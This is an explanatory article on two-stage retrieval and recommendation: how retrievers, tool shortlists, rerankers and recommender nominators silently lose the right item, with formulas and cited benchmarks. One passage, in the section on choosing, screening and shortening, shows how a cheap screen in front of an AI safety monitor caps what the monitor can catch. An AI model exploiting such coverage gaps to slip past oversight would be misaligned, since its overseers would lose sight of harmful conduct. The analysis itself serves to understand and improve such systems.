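# How retrieval and pre-filtering hide the right option from AI models and safety monitors

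## Two-stage selection and the limit set by the first stage

In many AI systems, a program that needs little compute first picks a few items from a large collection. A stronger model that needs more compute then chooses, answers or acts using only those items, so it cannot use anything the first program left out. Search engines, online shops, chatbots that store past conversations, and AI agents with many software tools work this way.

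Suppose a company's assistant has 2,000 tools, and a worker asks it when a customer's refund went through. A lightweight program first compares the request with every tool's description and passes the ten best matches to the model. These tools deal with orders, shipments and returns, and all look reasonable. The tool that reports refund times ranked fourteenth, so the model cannot call it, and nothing in the list of ten indicates that it exists.

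Mazhar, Maekawa and Bhutani (2026), in *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively*, tested nearly this case with a catalogue of 1,897 tools. They gave an agent the 50 tools that best matched each task and ran it with three different models. With all three, the agent failed every one of 75 retail tasks that each needed a chain of at least five tools. When given only the tools each task needed, the same models completed between 76% and 100% of the tasks. One task supplied a shipment number and a customer's name and asked when the refund was completed. The agent had to use the shipment to find the order, then the return request, the internal review, the finance refund and finally the completion time. The later tools in that chain have little in common with the wording of the request, so a search on the request alone tends to miss them.

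### The parts of the system

The full collection is the *catalogue*. The *first stage* is the low-compute step that narrows the catalogue to a *candidate set*, called a *shortlist* when the items are tools. The *downstream model* works from the candidate set. In the refund case, the downstream model is an *agent*, a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools and reading the results before taking the next step.

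The first stage is usually a *retriever*, a program that scores items against the request and returns the best few. The older method is keyword search. Its standard formula, BM25, gives an item points for each word it shares with the request, with more points for rare words and a correction for the item's length. It is fast, but it cannot match "car" to "automobile". The newer method uses *embeddings*. A neural network turns each text into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar lists. The system computes the lists for the catalogue in advance, so for each new request it only has to compute one more list and run a fast search for the closest matches. Both methods measure how closely an item resembles the request, which may differ from how useful the item is.

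Some systems add a *reranker*, a slower model that reads the request together with each candidate and puts the candidates in a better order. Rerankers are more accurate, but they take so much computation and time that systems can only run them on a limited number of candidates (*Reproducing Adaptive Reranking for Reasoning-Intensive IR*, 2026).

### Why builders use two stages

One reason for selecting in two stages is that a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, called the *context window*, is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives an example in which the descriptions of 58 tools from five connected services take up about 55,000 tokens before the conversation starts. Anthropic had seen tool descriptions reach 134,000 tokens in its own work.

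Models also choose less accurately from long lists. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Tool search tool*, Claude gets worse at picking the right tool when it has more than 30 to 50 to choose from. The tool search feature lets Claude search up to 10,000 tools by keyword or text pattern, and each search returns five by default. In Anthropic's tests on large tool libraries, the feature raised the accuracy of an older model, Claude Opus 4, from 49% to 74%. The stronger Opus 4.5 gained less, going from 79.5% to 88.1%.

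Two-stage selection can also save money. *Enrich-Retrieve-Rank* (Sorathiya, Zhang and Akhbari, 2026) compared ways of finding a tool in a catalogue of 7,278. Filling the prompt with tool descriptions cost $4.48 per thousand requests, while retrieving 15 tools and having a model rank them cost under 7 cents and was more accurate.

Online shops came to the same design earlier. *Information Discovery in E-commerce* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) traces it to catalogues so large that only a small fraction of the products will interest any one customer. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (Raja, Vats and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual division of labour, in which the first stage should let through everything relevant, even if some irrelevant items also get through, and the later stages should sort the results. Builders therefore have good reasons to use two stages,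 but problems arise when the first stage leaves out relevant items.

### Recall and the success formula

The usual measure of a first stage is *recall@k*, the share of the relevant items that appear among its first k results. When each request has exactly one right item, recall@k is the share of requests whose right item made the first k. When a request needs several items, recall can be high even if one of them is missing. If the shortlist has four of the five tools in the refund chain, recall is 80%, but the agent still cannot finish. *Tools Are Not Islands* (2026) therefore also reports *completeness*, the share of requests for which every needed tool is on the shortlist. In one of the libraries it uses, which has 2,032 tools, only 6.1% of the annotated tool sets consist of a single tool.

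A short formula connects the first stage to the final result. Divide the requests into those where the right item reached the downstream model and those where it did not. Let R be the share of requests where it did, *a* the success rate on those requests, and *b* the success rate on the rest. Then

success = R·a + (1 − R)·b

If *R* = 0.85, *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0, success is 0.85 × 0.95, or 80.75%. A perfect downstream model would raise that to 85%, a gain of 4.25 points. Keeping the same model and raising *R* to 0.95 would give 90.25%, a gain of 9.5 points. Per point, the two improvements have nearly the same effect, since one point of *a* adds *R* points of success and one point of *R* adds *a* − *b*. But the first stage has more room to improve, with 15 points left to gain compared with the downstream model's five.

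Setting b to zero is right whenever the output has to come from the candidate set. A recommender can show only products passed to it, and an agent can call only tools on its shortlist. Success then cannot exceed R, whatever model comes afterwards.

The first stage limits question answering less strictly, because a model can answer from memory or find a substitute in another document. *VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on questions about long PDF documents. With no document, the models scored between 11.6% and 21.4%. GPT-6 Astra scored 19.9% without a document and 80.2% when given the right pages. The no-document scores are only a rough guide to *b*, because a real system that missed the right pages would still pass on others. With *b* = 0.2 in the worked example, success starts at 83.75%, and raising *R* to 0.95 adds 7.5 percentage points instead of 9.5.

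### Which term is the weak one

Measured systems differ considerably in how often each stage loses the right option. With 7,278 tools, Sorathiya and colleagues found that the right tool was among the 15 candidates for about 56% of requests, and that the reranker then put it first about 70% of the time. The product, 39%, matches the success rate they observed. *Selection Is Retrieval, Abstention Is Not* (2026) reports results close to the worked example. On one class of requests to a catalogue of 70 actions, BM25 had a recall@5 of 81.9%, and the best reranker, working from those five candidates, put the right action first for 77.7% of all requests in the class, which implies an *a* of about 0.95.

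In memory tasks, finding the evidence can be the smaller problem. *MemTrace* (2026) examined 300 test questions about long conversation histories. A simple retriever missed the evidence for only 21 of them. For another 220, it found the right conversation, but the system under test still failed.

The table applies the formula to these cases with b = 0. The last two columns show the gain, in percentage points, from making one stage perfect and leaving the other unchanged.

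| Task | R | a | R·a | Perfect downstream model | Perfect first stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking from 7,278 tools | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.39 | +17 | +31 |
| Picking from 70 actions | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.78 | +4 | +17 |
| Answering from conversation memory | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.20 | +73 | +1 |

The last column is probably optimistic. It assumes that the downstream model would do as well on the newly found items as on the old ones, but items that are hard to retrieve may also be hard to use. The easiest way to raise R is to pass on more candidates, and a longer list can lower *a*. On the mathematics task in *OBLIQ-IR* (2026), the first 100 results held 41% of the relevant documents and the first 1,000 held 87%. Results from Mazhar and colleagues illustrate the drop in *a*. Once a complete chain of tools was in view, their method, which fetches tools as needed, answered correctly 81.9% of the time,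 compared with 53.3% for an agent given 500 tools from the start.

### Why a reranker cannot repair the loss

It is tempting to think that a good enough reranker will make up for a poor retriever. Okite, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *LUCid*, give a short proof that it cannot. Let G be the set of relevant items, Z_k the k items that the retriever returns, and Z_m the m items that the reranker keeps out of those k. Everything the reranker keeps was already in the retriever's results, so Z_m is a subset of Z_k. The relevant items in Z_m are therefore a subset of the relevant items in Z_k:

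|G ∩ Z_m| ≤ |G ∩ Z_k|

Dividing both sides by the size of G turns them into recall, so the reranker's recall can at best equal the retriever's recall@k. This holds for any reranker, so a better reranking model or prompt cannot raise this limit. On the 895 hardest queries in the LUCid benchmark, the best of five systems had the relevant conversation among its first ten results about 8% of the time, so even a flawless reranker of those ten would fail on the other 92%.

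Wang (2026), in *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking*, extends the bound to any ranking score that gives more credit for higher positions. A reranker reaches its maximum score by putting every relevant item it received at the top. Wang acknowledges that practitioners will find the theorem obvious, but argues that it is useful for the numbers it gives. On an Amazon film dataset, the retriever's first 100 results contained the right item for 2.95% of users, so no reranker of those 100 could score above 0.0295 out of a possible 1. The proof also shows that the limit depends on how many items the reranker can read. If the retriever returns 100 items and the reranker has room for only 30, the limit is recall@30.

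Some published tests hide the first stage's misses by inserting the right item into the candidate set before the reranker runs. In the formula, this sets R to 1, so the tests measure *a*. Wang found that scores on three Amazon datasets fell by 92% to 95% when a real retriever supplied the candidates instead.

*Guiding Retrieval using LLM-based Listwise Rankers* (2025) calls the limit the "bounded recall problem". A system can get past it by letting the later stage fetch more. Some rerankers pull in the neighbours of documents they have already ranked highly, and some agents can search again if the first results are poor. R then counts everything the system retrieves along the way, and it can be much higher. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), agents could search a catalogue of 511 tools as often as they liked. Two strong Claude models each found about 87% of the expected tools, so finding tools did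 not explain why one outperformed the other.

### Why the loss is silent

A retriever set to return ten items normally returns ten, even if the right one is not among them. It fills the list with the closest matches it finds, so even the wrong items resemble the request. In one test by Sorathiya and colleagues, the request was for a system to analyse callers' emotions for a Russian telecom company. The right tool was a model that recognises emotion in Russian speech, but its name shared no keywords with the request, and BM25 missed it. The tested system instead offered a generic customer-satisfaction scorer, which looks sensible to anyone who does not know about the right tool.

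In an example from *MemFail* (2026), a chatbot had stored a note that a woman named Amara writes to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. The retriever instead returned a vaguer note, that she writes during "certain visits to places", and another about her postcard collection. When asked whether she would write from a distant resort, the model answered "maybe", which was reasonable given those two notes but wrong.

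Ordinary logs are little help in finding options that the first stage missed, because they record only what the model received. The results from Anthropic's search tool list the tools it returned, so a tool ranked sixth, just below the cutoff, does not appear. A search that matches nothing returns an empty list, not an error. An engineer who later reads the transcript sees a plausible shortlist and a reasonable choice from it.

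Cutting off a prompt that is too long can also act as the first stage, even if the builder doesn't think of it as one. In one of the Amazon team's comparisons, the 7,278 tool descriptions didn't fit in the prompt, so the software cut the list off alphabetically. That removed 4,023 tools, so whether the model could choose a tool depended on where its name fell in the alphabet.

### Choosing, screening and shortening

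Most of the cases so far involve choosing among tools, documents, products or memories, but the same arithmetic applies to safety monitoring. A *monitor* is a separate system that reads an AI system's inputs, reasoning, outputs or actions and flags harmful ones. Reading everything takes a lot of compute on a busy service, so a classifier that needs less compute, or *screen*, can decide which conversations the monitor reads. If the screen passes on 85% of the harmful conversations and the monitor flags 95% of the harmful ones it reads, the system catches 80.75% of all harmful conversations. Here *b* is always zero, because the monitor cannot flag a conversation that never reaches it.

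The loss also occurs when a model works from a record that a system has shortened to save space. *SELD* (Lei and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a travel guide that says to drive on the right. A compression program drops that sentence. One model, asked which side cars drive on, still answers "the right" because that is its default guess. A check that compares the model's answers before and after the cut finds no change and approves the shorter guide. A second model, with a different default, then reads the shorter guide and answers "the left".

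Lei and Liu call this *silent evidence loss*, and their measurements suggest it is common. They deleted a key sentence from a text and, separately, an equally long sentence that did not matter. In 63% to 78% of cases, the model's answer stayed the same after either deletion. On another set of questions, about one in five correct answers stayed the same even though the text officially no longer contained enough information to answer. In such cases, the *b* in the formula is above zero, which raises the score and makes the missing evidence harder to notice.

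## Why a retriever ranks the right item too low

A retriever can score the right item too low or fail to score it at all. Passing more candidates to the next stage can recover an item that scored a little too low, but not one that the retriever never scored.

### Words that differ and words that mislead

If a customer searches an online shop for "glasses" and the product page says only "spectacles", BM25 gives the page no points for "glasses". This problem is called *vocabulary mismatch*. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, measured its effect on 46 short profiles of people and the things they like. BM25 did almost perfectly when requests and profiles used the same words. When the researchers replaced the items in the profiles with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, while the score of an embedding model, Qwen3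 Embedding, fell by 39%.

Embeddings handle synonyms better, but they can place two different things close together. *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (Archish S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured the angles between vectors from a small Qwen3 model. "Black tea" and "iced tea" were 33 degrees apart, compared with 62 degrees for "feta cheese" and "wrestling". A search for people who like iced tea can therefore return people who like black tea. A wrong item that is similar enough to compete with the right one is called a *distractor*. In the refund example, the tools for orders and returns were distractors.

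Some misses depend more on what the request is about than on how it is worded. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf retrievers have blind spots for particular entities, and that a small classifier can predict which entities these are.

### When relevance takes reasoning

Sometimes the right item shares neither words nor a topic with the request. A puzzle about making change with the fewest coins and a puzzle about comparing two strands of DNA can both call for dynamic programming, a technique that stores the answers to smaller problems and builds on them. A retriever that compares the two texts would find little similarity, though a programmer would see the connection after working out how to solve each puzzle.

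BRIGHT is a benchmark for retrieval that needs reasoning, with tasks such as finding coding problems that share a technique. Its 12 categories have between 7,900 and 414,000 documents each, and the relevant documents often share few keywords with the question. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two embedding models on BRIGHT questions and their relevant documents. For each test question, a model returned exactly as many documents as were relevant. On the training questions, the larger model found 98% of the relevant documents and the smaller one 96%. On new questions from the same categories, they found 25% and 15%. The models had memorised the training pairs without learning much about what makes a document useful.

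The later tools in the refund chain are hard to find for the same reason.

### Shortcuts and rules in the search

Exact search compares the request's vector with every vector in the catalogue, which is slow when the catalogue is large. Systems therefore often use *approximate nearest-neighbour search*, which searches only part of the index. One common method sorts the items into clusters in advance and searches only the clusters whose centres are closest to the request's vector.

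Suppose items lie on a number line in two clusters, one centred at 0 and the other at 10, and the system searches only the cluster whose centre is nearest the request. A request at 4.8 is nearer to 0, so the system searches that cluster. The right item, at 5.1, is in the other one. It is only 0.3 from the request, but the search misses it and returns an item at 3, which is six times as far away. Searching both clusters would find the right item but take longer.

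Builders also save memory and time by rounding the numbers that a model uses, which is called *quantization*. Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues (2026) found in *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* that a rounded model can keep its classification accuracy and still return a different top search result for 14% to 46% of requests. The top result is certain to stay first only if its lead over the runner-up is more than twice the largest error that rounding can cause in a score. If two items score 0.612 and 0.611, and rounding can shift each score by 0.001, they can change places.

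A different top result is not necessarily worse, and a system that passes along ten candidates can tolerate some changes in their order. As *When Does Low-Bit Quantization Preserve the Decisions of Vector Search?* (2026) points out, the candidate set changes only if an item inside it swaps places with an item outside it.

Hard rules remove items before any scoring, so raising *k* from 10 to 1,000 doesn't recover them. Suppose the company's assistant searches only tools labelled "returns" when a question mentions a return, but the refund tool is labelled "finance". Even a perfect retriever would then miss the tool. A rule that keeps only documents from the past year drops a three-year-old travel policy that is still in force. A language rule can drop the only manual for a machine because the manual is in German. Permission rules hide documents on purpose, but those documents also disappear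 without notice.

### How many sets can one vector per text return?

Even a model that understood every text perfectly would face a further limit if it had to turn each text into a single vector. A vector is a list of numbers, and its *dimension* is the length of that list. Vectors of a given dimension can produce only a limited number of different sets of results, and Weller and colleagues put a bound on that number.

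Take *n* documents, each with a vector of dimension *d* and length 1. The score of a document is the inner product of its vector with the request's vector, which lies between −1 and 1. Now suppose that for every possible set of *k* documents, some request puts those *k* at the top. Suppose also that each document in the set scores at least 2γ higher than each document outside it. This margin protects the result against noise and rounding. If C(*n*, *k*) is the number of different sets of *k* documents, then

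C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

or, solved for the dimension,

d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

The proof shows that the request vectors have to keep their distance from each other, and then counts how many fit:

1. Take two different sets, S and T, with request vectors u and w. Some document *i* is in S but not in T, and some document *j* is in T but not in S.
2. Request u scores *i* at least 2γ above *j*, and request w scores *j* at least 2γ above *i*. Adding the two inequalities shows that the inner product of (u − w) with the difference between the two document vectors is at least 4γ.
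3. Two vectors of length 1 differ by at most 2, so u and w must be at least 2γ apart.
4. Balls of radius γ around all the request vectors therefore do not overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ.
5. In *d* dimensions, a ball's volume grows with the *d*-th power of its radius. The large ball has room for at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d small ones, which equals (1 + 1/γ)^d. There is one small ball for each set.

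With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, the bound requires at least 425 dimensions for sets of 100 and at least 3,296 for sets of 1,000. Weller and colleagues say most web-scale search uses fewer than 1,000 dimensions and the largest research embeddings have around 4,096.

However, no embedding can achieve what these two figures describe. Wang, Yin and colleagues show in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* that the gap in scores can be at most about 1/√k when every set of *k* must be retrievable. For *k* = 100, that limit is about 0.1 however many dimensions the embedding has, but γ = 0.1 requires a gap of 0.2. For sets of ten, a gap of 0.2 is possible, and the bound falls to 52 dimensions.

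Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that getting the best possible margin for every set of *k* items in a catalogue of *n* requires a dimension that grows in proportion to *k* log(*n*/*k*), and that this is also sufficient. The required dimension therefore rises quickly with the size of the set but only slowly with the size of the catalogue.

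### How far the theorem reaches

When each request has one right item, the bound is very weak. With *k* = 1 and γ = 0.1, a catalogue of 2,000 tools needs at least 4 dimensions and a million tools need at least 6, while embedding models have hundreds or thousands. Even if a system had to be able to return any five of the 2,000 tools, as in the refund chain, the bound would be only 14. When a retriever misses a single tool, the cause is almost certainly something other than the number of dimensions, such as wording, reasoning, a shortcut or a rule.

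The theorem also requires the *k* right documents to take exactly the top *k* places. A first stage that passes on 50 candidates to supply five tools has a looser requirement, because the five can rank anywhere in the 50. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that they have no result for systems that are allowed some mistakes, and that they cannot predict which combinations will fail.

The theorem's practical importance therefore depends on whether people ask for arbitrary combinations of documents. Weller and colleagues argue that they increasingly do, citing a benchmark query for "Novels from 1849 or George Sand novels", which joins two otherwise unrelated groups. VentureBeat gives an example from software work: for almost any two proposed code changes, there may be some edit to which both are relevant. The benchmark has 325,000 documents and about 20 relevant ones per query, so there are roughly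 10^91 possible answer sets, and its 3,357 queries cover almost none of them. But most of those sets are collections of unrelated documents that nobody will ever want.

### Vectors trained on the answers

To see what the best possible embedding model could do, Weller and colleagues removed the language model. They gave every document and request its own vector and adjusted the numbers directly, using the right answers. Each pair of documents was the right answer to one request. For each number of dimensions, they added documents until training could no longer get every pair right. Training first failed at 10 documents with 4 dimensions, 99 documents with 18, and 626 documents with 45.

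They then fitted a curve to these points and extrapolated a breakdown at about 500,000 documents for 512 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096. The points stop at 45 dimensions, so this is a long extrapolation, and later work suggests that the curve reflects the training method more than the geometry. The researchers had used InfoNCE, a standard training objective that pushes the scores of a request's right documents above the rest. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a sigmoid objective, which treats each pairing of a request and a document as a separate yes-or-no question. With this objective, the experiment needed close to 5 dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents.

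### The LIMIT benchmark

Weller and colleagues also built a test in ordinary language, called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short profiles, each with a name and a list of just under 50 things the person likes. Its 1,000 requests all take the form "Who likes quokkas?", and each has exactly two right answers. All the right answers come from the same 46 profiles, the smallest number that can give every request a different pair (46 profiles form 1,035 pairs). A smaller version of the test contains only those 46 profiles.

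The table shows recall in percent. The first three rows are embedding models that make one vector per text. GTE-ModernColBERT is a *multi-vector* model, which keeps a separate vector for each word or piece of a word.

| Retriever | 46 profiles, recall@2 | 50,000 profiles, recall@2 | 50,000 profiles, recall@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding | 19.0 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Gemini Embedding | 33.7 | 1.6 | 10.0 |
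| Promptriever | 54.3 | 3.0 | 18.9 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 83.5 | 23.1 | 54.8 |
| BM25 | 97.8 | 85.7 | 93.6 |

These are poor results for questions that are easy to answer by reading the lists. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model, answered all 1,000 requests correctly when it had the 46 profiles in its prompt. Promptriever, the best of the embedding models, missed four out of five right profiles in the full collection, even with 100 results.

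### Why embedding models fail on LIMIT

LIMIT was built to illustrate the theorem, but the number of dimensions cannot be why the models fail on it. Archish S and colleagues cite an older mathematical result that 2*k* + 1 dimensions are always enough to rank *k* right documents first, if any positive margin will do. LIMIT has *k* = 2, so 5 dimensions suffice. The margin in that construction may be far too small for a real computer, but in the original experiment, the researchers fitted the 46 profiles in 12 dimensions by training the vectors directly. The models in the table have between 3,072 and 4,096 dimensions and still fail on the same 46 profiles.

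A more likely cause is that these models pack a whole text into one vector. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) describes the information lost by compressing texts of any length to a fixed size. In a profile with nearly 50 unrelated likes, quokkas contribute only a small part of the vector. BM25 avoids the problem because it matches the word itself. A multi-vector model compares each part of the request with every part of the profile and keeps the best match, so the other likes do not dilute the relevant one.

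Studies disagree about whether training can teach a model to handle such lists. Weller and colleagues trained a model on similar requests about other items, and its recall@10 rose from near zero to at most 2.8%. They concluded that unfamiliar text was not the cause. Archish S and colleagues trained a different model on some of LIMIT's requests and tested it on the rest. Its recall@10 rose from about 1% to 40%, and they concluded that unfamiliarity was a major cause.

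The 40% figure overstates the trained model's retrieval ability. All the right answers in LIMIT come from the same 46 profiles, and a model can learn which ones from the training requests. A model that learned only this, and ranked those 46 first in random order, would have a recall@10 of 22% and a recall@50 of 100%. The trained model's recall@50 was also 100%. When Wikum and colleagues trained a larger model in a similar way, its recall@2 on new requests was 6.8%, compared with the 4.3% expected from ranking the 46 in random order.

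Archish S and colleagues have better evidence that training helps. A model they trained on requests for two items at a time reached a recall@10 of 57% on LIMIT, and 33% on a version with different items, up from 3%. But training on LIMIT lowered the single-vector model's recall@100 on MS MARCO, a standard collection of web searches, from 63% to 38%. The multi-vector model lost about one point.

Wikum and colleagues tested more directly where retrieval fails. They kept the document vectors fixed and used the known answers to calculate, for each request, a vector that would retrieve the right documents. On nearly all of the 20 datasets, drawn from BRIGHT, LIMIT and the broader BEIR collection, these vectors gave a recall of at least 95%. The models' own request vectors rarely reached 50%. So the document vectors usually make it possible to retrieve the right documents, but the model produces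 the wrong request vector. The 95% is not a realistic target, because the calculation starts from the answers and can adjust at least 768 numbers for each request. But the result makes it unlikely that the failures on BRIGHT are due to too few dimensions.

Wikum and colleagues also proved that good request vectors can exist but be very hard to learn. In their artificial task, the right documents depend on whether a request contains an odd or even number of certain keywords, so changing one word can change the whole answer. A small neural network can represent this rule perfectly, but if a training method uses only averages over many examples, the number of measurements it needs grows exponentially with the vocabulary. The team calls the task contrived and shows that a method that can use individual examples solves it quickly. Real requests are unlikely to follow such a rule.

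### More vectors, or two kinds of search

If one vector per text is too few, a retriever can use several. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) considers requests with *m* conditions, each of which a document can meet in several ways. For example, a shopper might want a jacket that is red or blue, and also wool or cotton. The paper proves that for a particular family of such requests, a single vector needs a dimension that grows exponentially with *m*, while the total size of a multi-vector representation grows only as *m*^6. However, the construction in the proof uses about 772 million vectors per document even with two conditions, so it is no guide to the size of a real system.

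Their shopping benchmark, ANDOR, is more useful in practice. It has 50,000 products, including distractors that fail only a few of the conditions. Without special training, the multi-vector models did 2 to 10 times as well as the single-vector models, and after training they still did about twice as well. The gap also appeared within Jina Embeddings v4, which learned to produce both kinds of vectors in the same training, so a difference in training probably doesn't explain it. However, a multi-vector index has to store and compare many vectors for each text.

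A *hybrid* retriever runs a keyword search and an embedding search, then merges the results. According to VentureBeat, LIMIT's creators recommend this approach. The two searches tend to miss different items, since BM25 handles LIMIT's exact words and embeddings do better with its synonyms. If each search misses 30% of the right items and the misses are unrelated, only 9% of the right items are missed by both. In practice, the misses overlap. For example, both searches are likely to rank the finance tool in the refund chain low.

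## How the stages interact in search and recommendation

Builders often train and test each stage of a pipeline separately. A first stage and a ranker that each do well alone can still work badly together. The ranker can choose only from the items the first stage passes on, and in a live service the ranker's choices determine which clicks both stages can learn from.

### Several nominators and one ranker

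Large recommenders often run several first-stage programs side by side. *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2021) calls these programs *nominators*. In the paper's model, each nominator proposes one item from its own pool. A slower *ranker* then picks one of the proposals to show the user.

They measured performance by *regret*, the reward from the best item in the catalogue minus the reward from the item that the user saw. Regret splits into two parts:

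regret = (best in catalogue − best proposed) + (best proposed − item shown)

The nominators cause the first part of the regret and the ranker causes the second. Suppose the best item would earn 1.0, the best item the nominators propose would earn 0.7, and the ranker picks one that earns 0.6. The nominators have then lost 0.3 and the ranker 0.1. Unlike the success formula, which counts only hits and misses, regret also depends on how good the chosen item was.

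The team ran simulations with artificial data and with Amazon reviews, where the system earned a reward for naming a correct product category. The ranker could use all the information about an item, while each nominator could use only a random part of it. The two-stage systems did much better than the same limited models working alone, and adding nominators helped. Most of the regret came from the nominators when there were few of them, and from the ranker when there were many.

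Chance explains some of this success. About 10% of the options in the Amazon data earned a reward, so ten nominators choosing at random from separate pools would propose at least one good option about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Chance helps much less when only one item is right. Ten random proposals from a catalogue of 2,000 tools would include the refund tool 0.5% of the time.

### How a nominator can learn the wrong lesson

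Nominators can also fail in a way that more data does not fix. Hron and colleagues proved this for two common training methods, one in which every nominator learns from feedback on all items and one in which each learns only from feedback on items in its own pool.

An example from the proof has three items, A, B and C, with average rewards of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The first nominator's pool contains only A, so it always proposes A. The second nominator's pool contains B and C, so it should propose C.

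The second nominator predicts each item's reward as a weighted sum of two features, and it learns the weights. The first feature is 1 for B and 0 for the other items. The second is 1 for C, −1 for A and 0 for B. The prediction for B is therefore the first weight, which the nominator correctly learns to be 0.5. The prediction for C is the second weight, and the prediction for A is minus the second weight. Predicting C correctly requires a second weight of 1, but predicting A correctly requires −0.25. If the nominator trains on all three items, it learns a second weight halfway between these values, 0.375.

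| Item | Pool | True reward | Prediction after training on all items | Prediction after training on own pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First nominator | 0.25 | −0.375 | −1 |
| B | Second nominator | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | Second nominator | 1 | 0.375 | 1 |

After training on all items, the second nominator proposes B. The ranker receives A and B, so even a perfect ranker gets a reward of only 0.5. This is worse than picking one of the three items at random, which would give 0.58 on average. More data would not change the nominator's choice, because it already has the exact average rewards. It would need another feature that distinguishes A from C. The ranker has such a feature but never receives C.

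Training the second nominator only on its own pool fixes this example, because A no longer pulls the weight down. But in the proof's second example, which has four items, the nominator proposes the worst item in its pool when trained only on that pool and the best one when trained on everything, so neither method is safe in general.

Hron and colleagues state the result strongly in their abstract, writing that independent training of nominators can do no better than random recommendation. Their theorem is that the average regret per recommendation can stay above zero however much data the system collects, which is also true of a random recommender. They do not show how often real systems behave this way. Their proof uses linear models and, as they acknowledge, pools that are close to the worst possible. Each nominator also proposes only one item. If the second nominator could propose two,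 C would reach the ranker.

Independent training is less of a problem for the ranker. If a training method guarantees low regret on any set of candidates, the guarantee still holds when nominators choose the candidates.

### Unshown items get no clicks

In the three-item example, the nominator could learn every item's reward. A real service learns only about the items it shows. Suppose a shop shows one lamp 1,000 times and gets 50 clicks, and never shows a second lamp. Its logs would look the same whether 1% or 20% of customers would have clicked on the second lamp. A model trained on those logs can only produce a guess at the second lamp's click rate. If that guess is below 5%, the shop keeps showing the first lamp and never finds out whether the guess was right.

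A reranker can have the same gap in its training data. In *Two-Stage Session-based Recommendations with Candidate Rank Embeddings*, Sánchez Rodríguez, Wu and Khandwawala (2019) built a reranker for the fashion retailer Zalando. They trained it only on sessions in which the item the customer clicked was among the first stage's 100 candidates, so the training data included no clicked items that the first stage had missed.

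Missing feedback can also distort comparisons between systems. Zalando's team tested two neural recommenders on clicks from a row of similar products. The recommenders put the clicked product in their top 20 in 72% and 70% of cases, compared with 81% for a simple method that recommends products similar to the last one viewed. The team mentions a feedback loop in the live system as one possible reason for the gap. Customers could click only on products in the row, so the test favours any method that resembles the system that filled it.

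In *From Waste to Discovery*, Fan, Meng and colleagues (2026) studied the video feed of Taobao, a Chinese shopping platform. They found that the ranker overestimated clicks on videos from unfamiliar categories, meaning those a user had not seen recently. The ranker has little data on how that user reacts to such videos, so it relies on the reactions of other people, who are often fans of the category. It predicted about 15% more clicks than the unfamiliar videos received, compared with 4% more for familiar ones. When the team raised the scores of unfamiliar videos to get more of them into the feed, the excess grew to 24%.

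### Recycling high-scoring videos

Fan and colleagues took a different approach, using videos that the ranker had scored highly but that had lost out to others for a place in the feed. Taobao normally discards these scores. The team's system, URED, reuses them without retraining any model:

1. After each ranking pass, it saves the 200 highest-scoring videos that the user did not see.
2. Once a day, it combines each user's saved videos from the past 30 days and removes duplicates.
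3. It keeps only videos from categories that the user has not seen for a set period, which was 15 days in the experiments.
4. On the user's next visit, it adds up to 1,000 of these videos to the candidate set, and the usual ranker scores them again.

The idea is that a ranker with little information about a user tends to give middling scores, so a very high score suggests it had enough information to predict well. The team tested this on live traffic in experiments that each ran for more than a week. The table shows changes compared with users without URED.

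| Videos added to the candidate set | New categories seen | Total video views |
|---|---|---|
| High-scoring unshown videos from 30 days | +3.47% | +0.36% |
| High-scoring unshown videos from 1 day | +0.55% | +0.02% |
| Random videos from unfamiliar categories | +0.12% | −0.17% |

Only the 3.47% gain was statistically significant. With the 30-day version, users also watched 2.62% more videos to the end, a statistically significant increase. About 86% of the videos that reached users through URED came from unfamiliar categories, compared with 6% across the platform, but this is mostly because URED removes familiar categories on purpose. A more informative result is that users watched these videos past a minimum length about as often as they did the platform's average video.

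Heavy users got most of the benefit. The share of unfamiliar content rose by 8.9 percentage points for the most active users but did not rise for the least active, who generate few saved videos.

URED can't find good videos that the first stage always misses, because it only reuses videos that the first stage has already passed to the ranker. Adding random videos could reveal them. Doing so had little effect in this test, but the test measured only what users watched at the time, not whether the new clicks would improve later models.

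### When a longer list helps

One remedy is to pass on more candidates, since C would have reached the ranker if the nominator could propose two items. However, a longer list can also make the ranker less accurate.

Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues (2024), in *Drowning in Documents*, measured this trade-off with rerankers that score one document at a time. They tested 87 combinations of retriever, reranker and dataset, with lists of up to thousands of documents. In 75 combinations, reranking put more relevant documents in the top ten than the retriever alone did for at least one list length. In 44 of those, reranking the longest list gave a worse result than not reranking, and the longest list was the best choice in only 6.

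Some of the errors were strange. One request was about how a molecule called ML-SA1 binds to two human proteins. The retriever ranked a relevant paper first and a study of exercise for older people 3,646th. The reranker moved the exercise study up to third and the relevant paper down to 35th. If the retriever had passed on only a short list, the reranker would never have received the exercise study.

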